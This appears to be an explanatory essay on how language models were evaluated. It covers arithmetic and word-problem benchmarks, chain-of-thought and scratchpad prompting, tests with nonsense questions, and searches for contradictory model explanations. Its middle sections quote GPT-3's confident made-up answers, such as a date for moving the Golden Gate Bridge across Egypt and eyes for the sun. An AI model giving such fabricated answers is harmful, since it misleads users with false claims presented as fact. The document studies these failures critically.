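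By contrast, GPT-J was right 99.6% of the time on another of their tasks, converting decades to years, when given eight examples, and it was as accurate on rare numbers as on frequent ones. The task only requires adding a zero to the number in the question, and the model seems to have found this simple general rule. Such a model may therefore be able to reason about numbers in some operations but not others, and GPT-3's failures on long sums don't show that it had memorised the short ones.

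### Word problems and the limits of size

A word problem adds another difficulty, because the model has to decide what to calculate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published a collection of about 8,500 such problems, called GSM8K, with 1,000 of them reserved for testing. People wrote the problems by hand, and Cobbe and colleagues tried to avoid sets of near-identical questions that a model could solve with a template. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution takes three short steps:

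4 × 2 = 8 dozen

8 × 12 = 96 cookies

96 / 16 = 6 cookies each

Each problem takes two to eight steps of this kind, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the other 7,500 problems and their written solutions. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) report in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the full-size model scored 33% after this training. The models could use a calculator for the operations they wrote down, so many of the remaining mistakes must have come from choosing the wrong operation or misreading the question.

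A solution with many steps gives a model many chances to go wrong, and Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that such models had no way to correct an earlier mistake. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 81% of two-step problems but only 43% of eight-step ones. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem, the verifier scored them, and the highest-scoring one counted as the answer. This raised the full-size model's score to 55%, about the same improvement they would have expected from making the model 30 times bigger.

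Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend across their model sizes and estimated that, without a verifier, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80%, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. They called the estimate naive, and it assumed the same training problems and method. They thought GPT-3 itself might reach 80% with at least 100 times more training data.

Competition mathematics seemed even further out of reach. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) collected 12,500 high school contest problems across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. A model gets credit only for the exact final answer, such as 2/3. These problems often require a solver to find an approach, whereas most GSM8K problems need only a sequence of familiar operations. Cobbe and colleagues judged that, if trends at the time continued, even a moderate score on MATH would require an "exorbitant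 parameter count".

The pattern went beyond these two collections. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Gopher, found that increasing model size helped less with mathematics and logic than with other subjects. GPT-3 barely improved with size on MultiArith, an older set of word problems with several steps. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer directly and gave no examples, the version with 0.3 billion parameters solved 2.0% of the problems, and the version with 175 billion, more than 500 times larger, solved 3.3%.

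### One problem, answered twice

Wei and colleagues illustrate what was missing with the problem of working out how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 to make lunch and buying 6 more.

The usual few-shot prompt shows the model another problem followed only by its answer. The model then answers the new problem in the same form, and here it outputs 27. The mistake has no obvious source. Ignoring the apples used for lunch would have given 29, and ignoring the new apples would have given 3.

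With a different prompt, in which the example's answer includes its working, the model writes out the steps for the apples too:

23 − 20 = 3

3 + 6 = 9

This time the answer, 9, is right. Both prompts contain the same question about apples and the same worked-example question about tennis balls, and differ only in the form of the example's answer.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, offered an explanation based on how these networks are built. To produce each token, the network passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. If the next token has to be the answer, the network must subtract 20 from 23, hold the result in its internal activity and add 6 to it, all in a single pass. If it can write "3" first, the next pass can read that number from the text and only has to add 6.

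Writing down an intermediate result also makes it exact. Inside the network, a value can be slightly off, and the error may grow from layer to layer. Once the network has chosen the token "3", later steps work from exactly 3, even if 3 is wrong.

This account fits GPT-3's poor results on problems with three single digits. To answer "What is 6 + (4 × 8)?" directly, it had to calculate 32 and then add 6 without writing down the 32. It solved only 21.3% of these problems, although it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Some of the errors may have come from the multiplication itself, which Brown and colleagues did not test separately for single digits.

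### How researchers and users got models to show their work

According to Wei and colleagues, researchers trained a model as early as 2017 to solve word problems by writing out intermediate steps. Users of GPT-3 later found that they could get it to write such steps with a prompt, without further training. In July 2020, AI Dungeon players and people with early access to GPT-3 noticed that it failed many simple arithmetic problems when they asked for the answer outright, but could solve some of them if they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

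An early user's post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, tried something similar with programming. The user asked GPT-3 how to add up the items in a list by a method that repeats itself, and said that the answer involved two steps, which GPT-3 then supplied. In the comments, the user recalled nearly giving up several times before finding prompts that worked. Such reports showed that GPT-3 could sometimes solve a problem this way, but a few successful dialogues aren't enough to estimate how often.

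In late 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer, and measured the effect on several tasks. In addition problems, the scratchpad includes the carrying step, which GPT-3 had often missed. For 29 + 57, it first shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and finally the answer, 86.

Researchers fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with up to ten digits. Models trained to give only the answer failed completely on the nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models trained to write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad solved some of these problems, and larger models solved more. This is better evidence that the models had learned a method for addition than a high score on familiar lengths, because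 the training data contained no sums that long.

Scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at a given *x*. Given four solved examples, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% of new problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it calculated each term first. Calculating each term first also raised the score of a smaller model, fine-tuned on such problems, from 31.8% to 50.7%.

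Scratchpads did not always help. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 programming tasks written by people, it predicted the programs' results correctly in 5% of cases with a scratchpad and 10% without one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a scratchpad preserves earlier results but does not check that each step follows from the one before.

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompts that raised scores on word problems without any new training. They wrote eight example problems with the reasoning in ordinary sentences and used the same eight for most of their word-problem datasets. On GSM8K, the score of text-davinci-002 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier.

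"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested possible explanations for why writing out reasoning before the answer improved results. If the model only benefited from producing more tokens before the answer, a row of dots should have helped as well, but it didn't. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Asking for only an equation before the answer helped with easy problems but not much with GSM8K.

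In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Google's LaMDA wrote "4 + 20 * 0.25" and gave the result as 6. The expression takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it actually equals 9, which happens to be the correct total. When LaMDA wrote sentences instead, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total.

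The model might still have learned from the examples how to solve that kind of problem. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues removed the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. After the model wrote its reasoning, they included that reasoning in a second prompt to get the final number. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7% for text-davinci-002.

Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and its smaller versions on MultiArith, which makes it possible to compare the same models with and without steps:

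| Model | No examples, answer only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 1.5% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

The row for the original full-size GPT-3 is the most informative about early models. Text-davinci-002's later training could have included worked solutions, but the original model had no instruction tuning, and its score with eight examples still rose from 8.1% to 44.3%. The tests always used the most likely next word, so random sampling didn't cause the differences between prompts.

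The size of the gain depended on the wording of the added sentence. On the same problems, text-davinci-002 scored 57.5% with "Let's think" and 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof". It scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", close to the 17.7% it scored with no added sentence. The phrases that raised accuracy were generally those that led the model to write out its reasoning.

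Models sometimes reached the right answer and then made it wrong by adding a needless step. In one problem, 15 people go to a restaurant, 8 of them are children who eat free, and each adult meal costs $5. Text-davinci-002 correctly calculated that the seven adults would pay $35, but then added the number of children to the bill and answered $43. Kojima and colleagues found that this kind of error was common when the prompt gave no examples.

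### What the higher scores mean

GPT-3 could do much better on MultiArith than its score of 8.1% suggested. This supports Branwen's point that a failed prompt cannot prove an ability is absent. Wei and colleagues likewise described ordinary prompting as only a lower bound on what a model can do. Some of the failures in the earlier tests therefore came from asking GPT-3 for an answer at once, without having it write out its working first.

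But the comparison with a student also shows why the earlier scores were partly right. They correctly measured how well GPT-3 solved these problems in a single pass, which is how it usually answered people's questions. The model did not usually work through a problem when it needed to. Even with eight worked examples, the original GPT-3 failed more than half of the MultiArith problems, which are meant for schoolchildren.

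Only a minority of the remaining errors were slips in arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues had a calculator redo the operations in text-davinci-002's written solutions, its GSM8K score rose only from 46.9% to 49.6%. In most of the problems it still got wrong, it had presumably set up the wrong calculation or left out a step. Weaker models had more trouble with arithmetic. A calculator raised the score of UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, from 19.1% to 42.7% on another set of word problems.

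Prompting for steps also did little to help small models. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 gained about two points on MultiArith, and its instruction-tuned counterpart dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. GPT-2 did slightly worse on MultiArith when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, so better prompts could not have fixed the problem. Of the GPT-3 versions, only the full-size one seems to have been able to make much use of written steps.

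This limit applies only to prompting, since small models could benefit from writing out intermediate steps if they had suitable training. Nye and colleagues' models learned to use a scratchpad with at most 1 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues had also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, which solved 20.6% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote out its solutions and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

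The benefits also varied by task. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, text-davinci-002's score fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when it was prompted to think step by step. Ye and Durrett found that explanations brought older versions of GPT-3 only small gains on reading tasks. Written steps help most when a problem breaks into parts, each with a definite result that the next part uses.

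Better training soon made the forecast of 10¹⁶ parameters outdated as well. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes how a larger model, GPT-3.5, generated word problems with solutions written as short Python programs. Fine-tuning on these problems raised the GSM8K score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it above 80%. This did not refute the calculation by Cobbe and colleagues, which assumed fixed training data, but their calculation was a poor guide to what was possible two years later. By autumn 2026, leading models were proving long-standing conjectures in research mathematics.

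## GPT-3 on nonsense questions

Unlike the problems in the arithmetic tests, some questions have no right answer, and a sensible reply has to point out what is wrong with them. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, tried such questions on GPT-3 soon after its release, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020). In a Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to work out whether the other party is a person or a machine. Lacker wanted to see how close GPT-3 came to passing.

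Lacker began every session with a prompt that OpenAI suggested for answering questions. It contained five sensible questions, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence. The questions were about life expectancy in the United States, two presidents, the party of one of them and the winner of the 1995 World Series. With this prompt, GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs, before Lacker moved on to stranger questions.

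| Question | GPT-3's answer |
| --- | --- |
| How many eyes does my foot have? | Two |
| How many eyes does the sun have? | One |
| How do you sporgle a morgle? | "By using a sporgle" |
| How many bonks are in a quoit? | Three |
| How many rainbows does it take to jump from Hawaii to seventeen? | Two |
| Do you understand these questions? | "I understand these questions" |

GPT-3 also named presidents of the United States for years before the country existed, including William Penn for 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I for 1600. Lacker considered these good guesses in a sense, because both were prominent political figures with authority over some part of colonial America. Neither answer mentioned that there was no president at the time.

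The prompt partly explains this behaviour. GPT-3 continues the text it is given, and in this text every question receives a confident answer. None of the answers says "I don't know" or objects to the question, so the most likely continuation is another confident answer. The example answers also follow a pattern of repeating words from the question and adding the missing fact. Once GPT-3 has written "The sun has", a number is a very likely next word. "No" would also fit, but nothing in the prompt suggests it.

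Each answer becomes part of the text that GPT-3 continues. After GPT-3 says that the sun has one eye, the text contains an example of a nonsense question with a confident answer, which makes GPT-3 more likely to answer the next one confidently too. GPT-3 said that a foot has two eyes immediately after saying that a giraffe has two, which may be another case of the copying from recent answers that Zhao and colleagues measured.

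Lacker warns in the post that a different prompt can drastically change GPT-3's behaviour, and links to one that handles nonsense questions.

### Hofstadter and Bender's questions

The best-known examples came two years later, in a June 2022 article in *The Economist* by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that networks like GPT-3 were not conscious. *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprints the article. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had invented questions to expose what Hofstadter called a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath GPT-3's fluent prose.

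Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It wrote that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a falling grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into infinitely many pieces. When asked why President Obama does not have a prime number of friends, it replied that this was "because he is not a prime number".

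The last reply is also a weak argument. It is worded as a reason and repeats the question's key words, but the fact that a person is not a number has no bearing on how many friends that person has. It also relies on the question's unsupported premise that the number of Obama's friends was not prime.

Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. In his view, the model has no concepts and only draws on a huge amount of text. Since no text describes dropping salt on a galaxy, the model "just starts babbling randomly". Hofstadter thought that most users missed this because they asked easy questions with answers in publicly available text. He left open whether future systems that combine language with perception and action might recognise absurd questions.

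GPT-3's answers fit the type of question, so they were not quite random. It gave a date when the question asked "when", a number when it asked "how many", and breakfast food when it asked about the eggs. But the details were evidently made up. When Sejnowski repeated two of the questions, the date of the bridge's second trip across Egypt changed from 2016 to 1978, and the record for walking across the English Channel went from 18 hours and 33 minutes to 10 hours and 33 minutes.

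The question about the Channel is less absurd than Hofstadter and Bender intended. In 2015, a Sudanese refugee walked almost the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. GPT-3's answers were still wrong, but a well-informed person might have answered the question instead of rejecting it.

More seriously, the article doesn't give the prompt, the temperature or the number of questions that Hofstadter and Bender tried. If they used a prompt like Lacker's, its examples made GPT-3 more likely to answer every question.

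### A prompt that allows "yo be real"

In 2020, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded to Lacker with a new prompt, which *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) describes. The prompt introduced a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples of nonsense questions with that reply. Cammarata's explanation was that GPT-3 continues the text as the AI in the conversation would, rather than aiming for the right answer, so the prompt has to establish what that AI can do.

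With this prompt, GPT-3 responded to the question about bonks in a quoit with "yo be real". The first word, "yo", had a probability of about 36%, and the next most likely, "A", had 17.5%. When the tester entered "A" by hand, GPT-3 went on to say that a quoit has two bonks. The objection and the made-up answer were both likely continuations, and the prompt affected which was more likely.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* then tried a longer prompt on more questions, at temperature 0. The prompt had 13 solved examples, five of them nonsense. The results below count a question as correctly sorted if it was sensible and GPT-3 answered it, or if it was nonsensical and GPT-3 rejected it.

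| Kind of question | Example | Correctly sorted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |
| Common factual question | What is the age of the universe? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| About something physically impossible | Can a human swallow an elephant whole? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |

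GPT-3 could correctly classify a question as sensible and still answer it falsely. For example, it said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. The only nonsense question it failed to reject was how to calculate the volume of a square, a mistake that people also make.

GPT-3 rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has, but answered that a chicken has two and a spider has eight. It also rejected a question about a pencil's kidneys but answered one about a cow's. The questions in each set differ only in one noun, so GPT-3 can't have sorted them by their form.

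But GPT-3 also relied on superficial features of the examples. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, because both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsensical. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed this, and the score of 10 out of 10 for common questions includes the corrected answer.

GPT-3 also rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. It rejected three questions about rainbows in Hawaii after an example about rainbows and Hawaii, and "Where do people learn to play piano?" after an example about rocks learning the piano. The table leaves out these questions and the five sensible questions used as comparisons for the foot, the pencil and the square. With both groups included, GPT-3 rejected 13 of 49 sensible questions, or 27%, compared with 93% of the nonsense questions.

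In 2022, two people answered Hofstadter by telling GPT-3 how to respond to nonsense questions. A user of the online forum LessWrong called "rictic" told text-davinci-002 to say "yo be real" to nonsense, and tossed a coin before each question to decide whether it should be sensible. rictic made only one attempt and published it. GPT-3 distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the sensible ones. Sejnowski told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" where appropriate, and it then rejected the questions about the Channel and the bridge.

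Sejnowski concluded that GPT-3 is "not clueless when properly primed", but the evidence was limited to two nonsense questions and, for comparison, one sensible question about the 1992 Olympics. In another trial, Sejnowski asked GPT-3 for an explanation whenever a question was nonsense or had no clear answer. GPT-3 rejected "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense because ants come in many sizes. This was partly because the instruction grouped unclear questions with nonsense, but most people would have given a rough height.

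### Nonsense, or only unusual?

Ernest Davis, who had compiled the list of 157 GPT-3 runs with Marcus, suspected that with the prompt from LessWrong, GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He published a test of this on 19 June 2022 (Davis 2022). If he was right, GPT-3 should also say "yo be real" to sensible questions that people rarely ask.

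Davis noticed a flaw in the original instruction, which was that people say "yo be real" in response to nonsense but also to questions they couldn't reasonably be expected to answer. Davis therefore told GPT-3 to answer the question if it could, to say "I don't know" if the question made sense but it didn't know the answer, and to say "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. The prompt included an example of each. Davis then asked 25 questions and published all the results.

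| Response | Number of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Are there as many muses as planets? |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Does anyone in the city of Minneapolis play the clarinet? |
| An answer | 7 | Does Lady Gaga own Radio City Music Hall? (No) |

Three of the four questions that GPT-3 called nonsense were meaningful, as Davis had predicted. One of them was the first question in the table, and its answer is no, because there are nine muses and eight planets. Another was whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. Five of the seven answers were right. Davis judged that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but was "certainly not reliable".

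The results support Davis's suspicion only in part. Nearly all 25 questions were unusual, yet GPT-3 labeled very few of them nonsense. More often, it failed by answering "I don't know" when general knowledge was enough. It gave this answer when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad* and whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, though a simple inference from dates answers both questions. Charlemagne, for example, died almost seven centuries before Columbus reached America.

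The test also provides little evidence of how well GPT-3 detects real nonsense, because it included almost none. Probably the best example was a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, which GPT-3 rejected.

A commenter on the LessWrong post tried a similar check with the original two-way instruction. GPT-3 rejected a nonsense question about a poppycock revealing its inner confabulation. But it also said "yo be real" when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and how large a house the 19th-century writer Lysander Spooner grew up in. The commenter concluded that, in this setting, GPT-3 treated anything it couldn't answer as nonsense.

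That is slightly overstated, because GPT-3 answered several obscure yes-or-no questions with a flat "yes" or "no". For instance, it answered that Erasmus Darwin had visited the Channel Islands. When Davis ran some of the 25 questions with the two-way instruction, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to those it had previously answered with "I don't know", instead of rejecting them.

The commenter then added "don't know" as a third choice. GPT-3 moved the questions about Harding and Spooner to that category and kept the nonsense questions in "yo be real". This suggests that the first instruction caused some of the confusion because it offered no suitable response for an unknown fact. But in another run with the same three choices, GPT-3 again called the question about Harding's ancestors nonsense. These runs used the default temperature of 0.7, so a single response to a question is weak evidence of how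 GPT-3 usually treated it.

### Unable to tell, or not asked to?

GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense at least some of the time. When a prompt allowed it to object, it rejected far more nonsensical questions than sensible ones, even if the questions about Hawaii and pianos are counted against it. A model that couldn't tell the difference would have rejected both equally often. GPT-3 may have answered nonsense questions because Lacker's prompt, and perhaps Hofstadter and Bender's, gave it no reason to object. Its answer about the eyes of the sun therefore doesn't show that it had no information about whether the sun has eyes. The dispute over GPT-3's failures in everyday situations also concerned the difference between having an ability and using it.

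But a model can tell many sensible questions from nonsense without understanding them. "Kidneys" rarely appears with "pencil" in sensible text, and "Obama" rarely appears with "prime number". GPT-3 could have relied on which words usually go together, which would also explain why it rejected the sensible question about muses and planets.

Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that the instruction makes the task easier by announcing that nonsense is coming. The effect can be large, as a calculation with the commenter's rough guesses shows. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and evidence changes them like this:

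odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

A reader who objects only when 80% sure that a question is nonsense needs odds of 4 to 1. If the reader expects one question in three to be nonsense, the starting odds are 1 to 2, so the evidence has to be 8 times more likely for nonsense than for sense. An odd combination of words might be enough. If only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, as in ordinary text, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and the evidence has to be about 40,000 times more likely for nonsense. Someone who knows what a bridge is and how large Egypt is has evidence that strong, but a model that goes by word combinations may not.

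On this argument, Hofstadter was right that GPT-3's failure to object without a warning revealed something about its grasp of the questions. But this can't fully explain the failure, because the five examples in Lacker's prompt also set a pattern of answering every question, and GPT-3 might have followed it even with strong evidence that a question was absurd. To separate these influences, a tester could have used a prompt in which somebody occasionally says "I don't know" or corrects a mistaken question, without warning that some questions would be nonsense, but none of these tests did.

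The dispute mattered less to users because, as with the grape juice question, they couldn't know in advance that they needed a special prompt. With the default prompt, they would have got a confident, made-up answer.

### From unprompted objections to new benchmarks

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a user found that it handled Hofstadter and Bender's questions without the special prompt. In 2023, Hofstadter publicly revised the general view behind the article. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces parts of an interview from that year, in which he described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic.

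By that time, the old questions had appeared in a magazine and on many web pages, so later researchers needed new ones. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 leading models abstain, meaning that they decline to give a definite answer when a question doesn't allow one. Abstention is a broader ability than spotting nonsense, and the 20 datasets include questions with false premises as well as questions with unknown answers, missing details, outdated information or room for opinion.

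Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Further training for reasoning, which had greatly improved models' mathematics, made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, increased abstention but didn't solve the problem. GPT-3's results with "yo be real" had been similar.

BullshitBench, a 2026 benchmark by Peter Gostev, focuses on nonsense questions. They are much harder to recognise as nonsense than those about the sun's eyes, because they combine real technical terms in a way that looks legitimate. An invented example in this style is "How should we adjust our database's vesting schedule to reduce read latency?" A vesting schedule determines when employees receive their shares, so a database doesn't have one.

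The second version has 100 such questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques, such as citing a plausible framework that doesn't exist or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge whether each response clearly rejects the question, raises some doubts but still engages with it, or accepts the nonsense. Arena, an AI model comparison platform that published the results, reports that the judges agree about 80% of the time.

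The first six scores below come from Arena. The GPT-5.5 chat score comes from the project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, where Gostev added it on 7 May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Clear rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |
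| GPT-5.5 chat | OpenAI | 34% |

Several of these companies have since released stronger models, but the families' scores differed widely even among models with similar abilities in other areas. Size doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion. The gap used to be narrower. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's models pulled ahead. Arena concluded that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that the ability doesn't simply come with scale.

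More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made results worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it spends the extra effort constructing an answer. This would also explain the drop in AbstentionBench. Writing out steps had helped GPT-3 with word problems, but those problems all had solutions.

The scores depend heavily on what counts as a rejection. GPT-5.5 chat clearly rejected 34 questions and accepted 27, but in the other 39 it raised doubts and still engaged with the question. It therefore noticed a problem in 73 of the 100 questions, while the headline figure counts only the 34 clear rejections. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* objects that the benchmark mixes detecting nonsense with a particular style of response. It reports a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and its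 agreement with any top-scoring model. If agreement means receiving the same grades, that figure adds little, because a model that often matches one with 91% clear rejections must have many clear rejections too. The objection is still sound, and it brings back the old question of whether a model fails to notice nonsense or notices it but doesn't say so.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, is also one of the three judges and might favour responses like its own. The other two judges come from OpenAI and Google, whose models did much worse, so this bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. A bigger weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. To find out whether the leading models recognise nonsense or just reject unfamiliar technical questions, a tester would have to mix in strange but meaningful ones, as Davis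 did in 2022.

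## Models trained to explain themselves that contradict their own explanations

GPT-3 usually gave a reason only when asked for one, as in the question about the prime number of Obama's friends. Other researchers had already been training models to give a reason with every answer. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) created a large dataset for this purpose, *e-SNLI*, by adding human-written reasons to SNLI. SNLI is a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, with image captions as the premises. Ye and Durrett later also used e-SNLI to prompt GPT-3 for explanations.

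| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Human explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck | A man is touching a truck | entailment | Leaning over the truck implies touching it |
| An adult dressed in black holds a stick | An adult is walking away, empty-handed | contradiction | Someone holding a stick is not empty-handed |
| Two doctors perform surgery on patient | Two doctors are performing surgery on a man | neutral | Not every patient is a man |

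The 6,325 crowdworkers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations and found an error rate of about 10% overall and about 20% for entailment, where workers often justified only part of the hypothesis.

Explanations seemed to offer some protection against spurious cues. A network that saw only the hypotheses got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, since words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A similar network trained to write explanations from the hypotheses alone got only about 7 of 100 explanations right. So a correct explanation is better evidence than a correct label that a model has used both the premise and the hypothesis.

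The researchers built two types of model. The first chose a label and then explained it. Its labels were right 84% of the time, but when the researchers checked 80 correctly labelled items, only 35% of the explanations were right. The second type wrote an explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from that explanation alone. Its best version got 82% of the labels and 64% of the explanations right. This version also differed from the first type in having an attention mechanism, which let it focus on individual words of the two sentences. Without attention, 50% of the explanations were right.

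All of these were recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. They were much smaller than GPT-3 and could do only this task, so they were forerunners of large language models.

### Searching for contradictions

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested whether the best explain-first model would give contradictory explanations for different hypotheses about the same premise.

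Their search uses a second network that does the task in reverse. Given a premise and an explanation, it writes a hypothesis that might have led to that explanation. On test items, it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word about a third of the time. One search went as follows:

1. The model received the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow". It answered "entailment" and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside."
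2. A program made a list of statements that contradict this explanation. It can delete a "not" or move the key words into a sentence pattern typical of another label. Here the explanation fits the entailment pattern "X is Y", and the contradiction pattern "X is not Y" gives "Snowboarding is not done outside."
3. The reverse network received the premise and this contrary statement, and wrote a new hypothesis, "The guy is outside."
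4. The original model received the premise with the new hypothesis. It answered "contradiction" and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside." This sentence was on the list from step 2, so the search had found a contradiction.

The new hypothesis should have been the easier one, because anyone who is outside in the snow is outside.

The researchers collected the sentence patterns by hand from e-SNLI, whose writers had often used the same few phrasings. For "Dog is a type of animal", the patterns produce 15 kinds of contrary statement, some as clumsy as "not all dog are animal". Only 2.6% of the test items had explanations that neither contained "not" nor fitted a pattern.

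Starting from the 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Many of these were the same two explanations reached through different hypotheses, and 540 distinct pairs remained without the duplicates. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." They therefore estimated the number of realistic pairs as

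0.82 × 540 ≈ 443

which is about 4.5% of the number of test items.

The search deliberately looked for hypotheses that would cause a contradiction, so the 4.5% figure doesn't measure how often a user would see one. But the search missed any contradiction that the model worded differently from the statements on the list. Some of the pairs it counted are less clear than the snowboarding example. "Biker and man are different" and "A biker is a man" could both be true if the first only means that the words have different meanings.

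The researchers found no contradictions when they searched by hand. They read the explanations for the first 50 test items, then 37 explanations that mentioned women, snowboarding or prisoners, topics on which the automatic search had found contradictions. They also tried some hypotheses that earlier researchers had designed to confuse such models. The model correctly explained that not all birds are swans and, when they swapped the two words, that a swan is a bird. Someone who tested the model this way could easily have concluded that it was consistent.

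### A bad explanation or a bad decision?

Contradictory explanations can come from a faulty decision as well as from an unfaithful explanation. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers questions about a picture. When asked whether the picture shows an animal, the model says yes, because there is a dog. When asked whether it shows a husky, the model says no, because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog for one question and missed it for the other, in which case both explanations are faithful. The researchers did not investigate which kind of fault caused the contradictions they found.

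Their model predicted its label from the explanation alone, so the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside" must have led to the wrong label. In that case the decision itself was faulty, and the explanation was part of it. But the sentence doesn't show why the network generated it after a small change to the hypothesis.

### Contradictions in stronger models

In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), Jang, Majumder and colleagues applied an improved search to three models based on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-3. The system from *NILE* (2020) writes an explanation for each possible label before choosing one. WT5-base, a 220-million-parameter version of Google's T5, gives an answer followed by an explanation. CAGE writes an explanation and then uses it to answer everyday questions from the CoS-E dataset.

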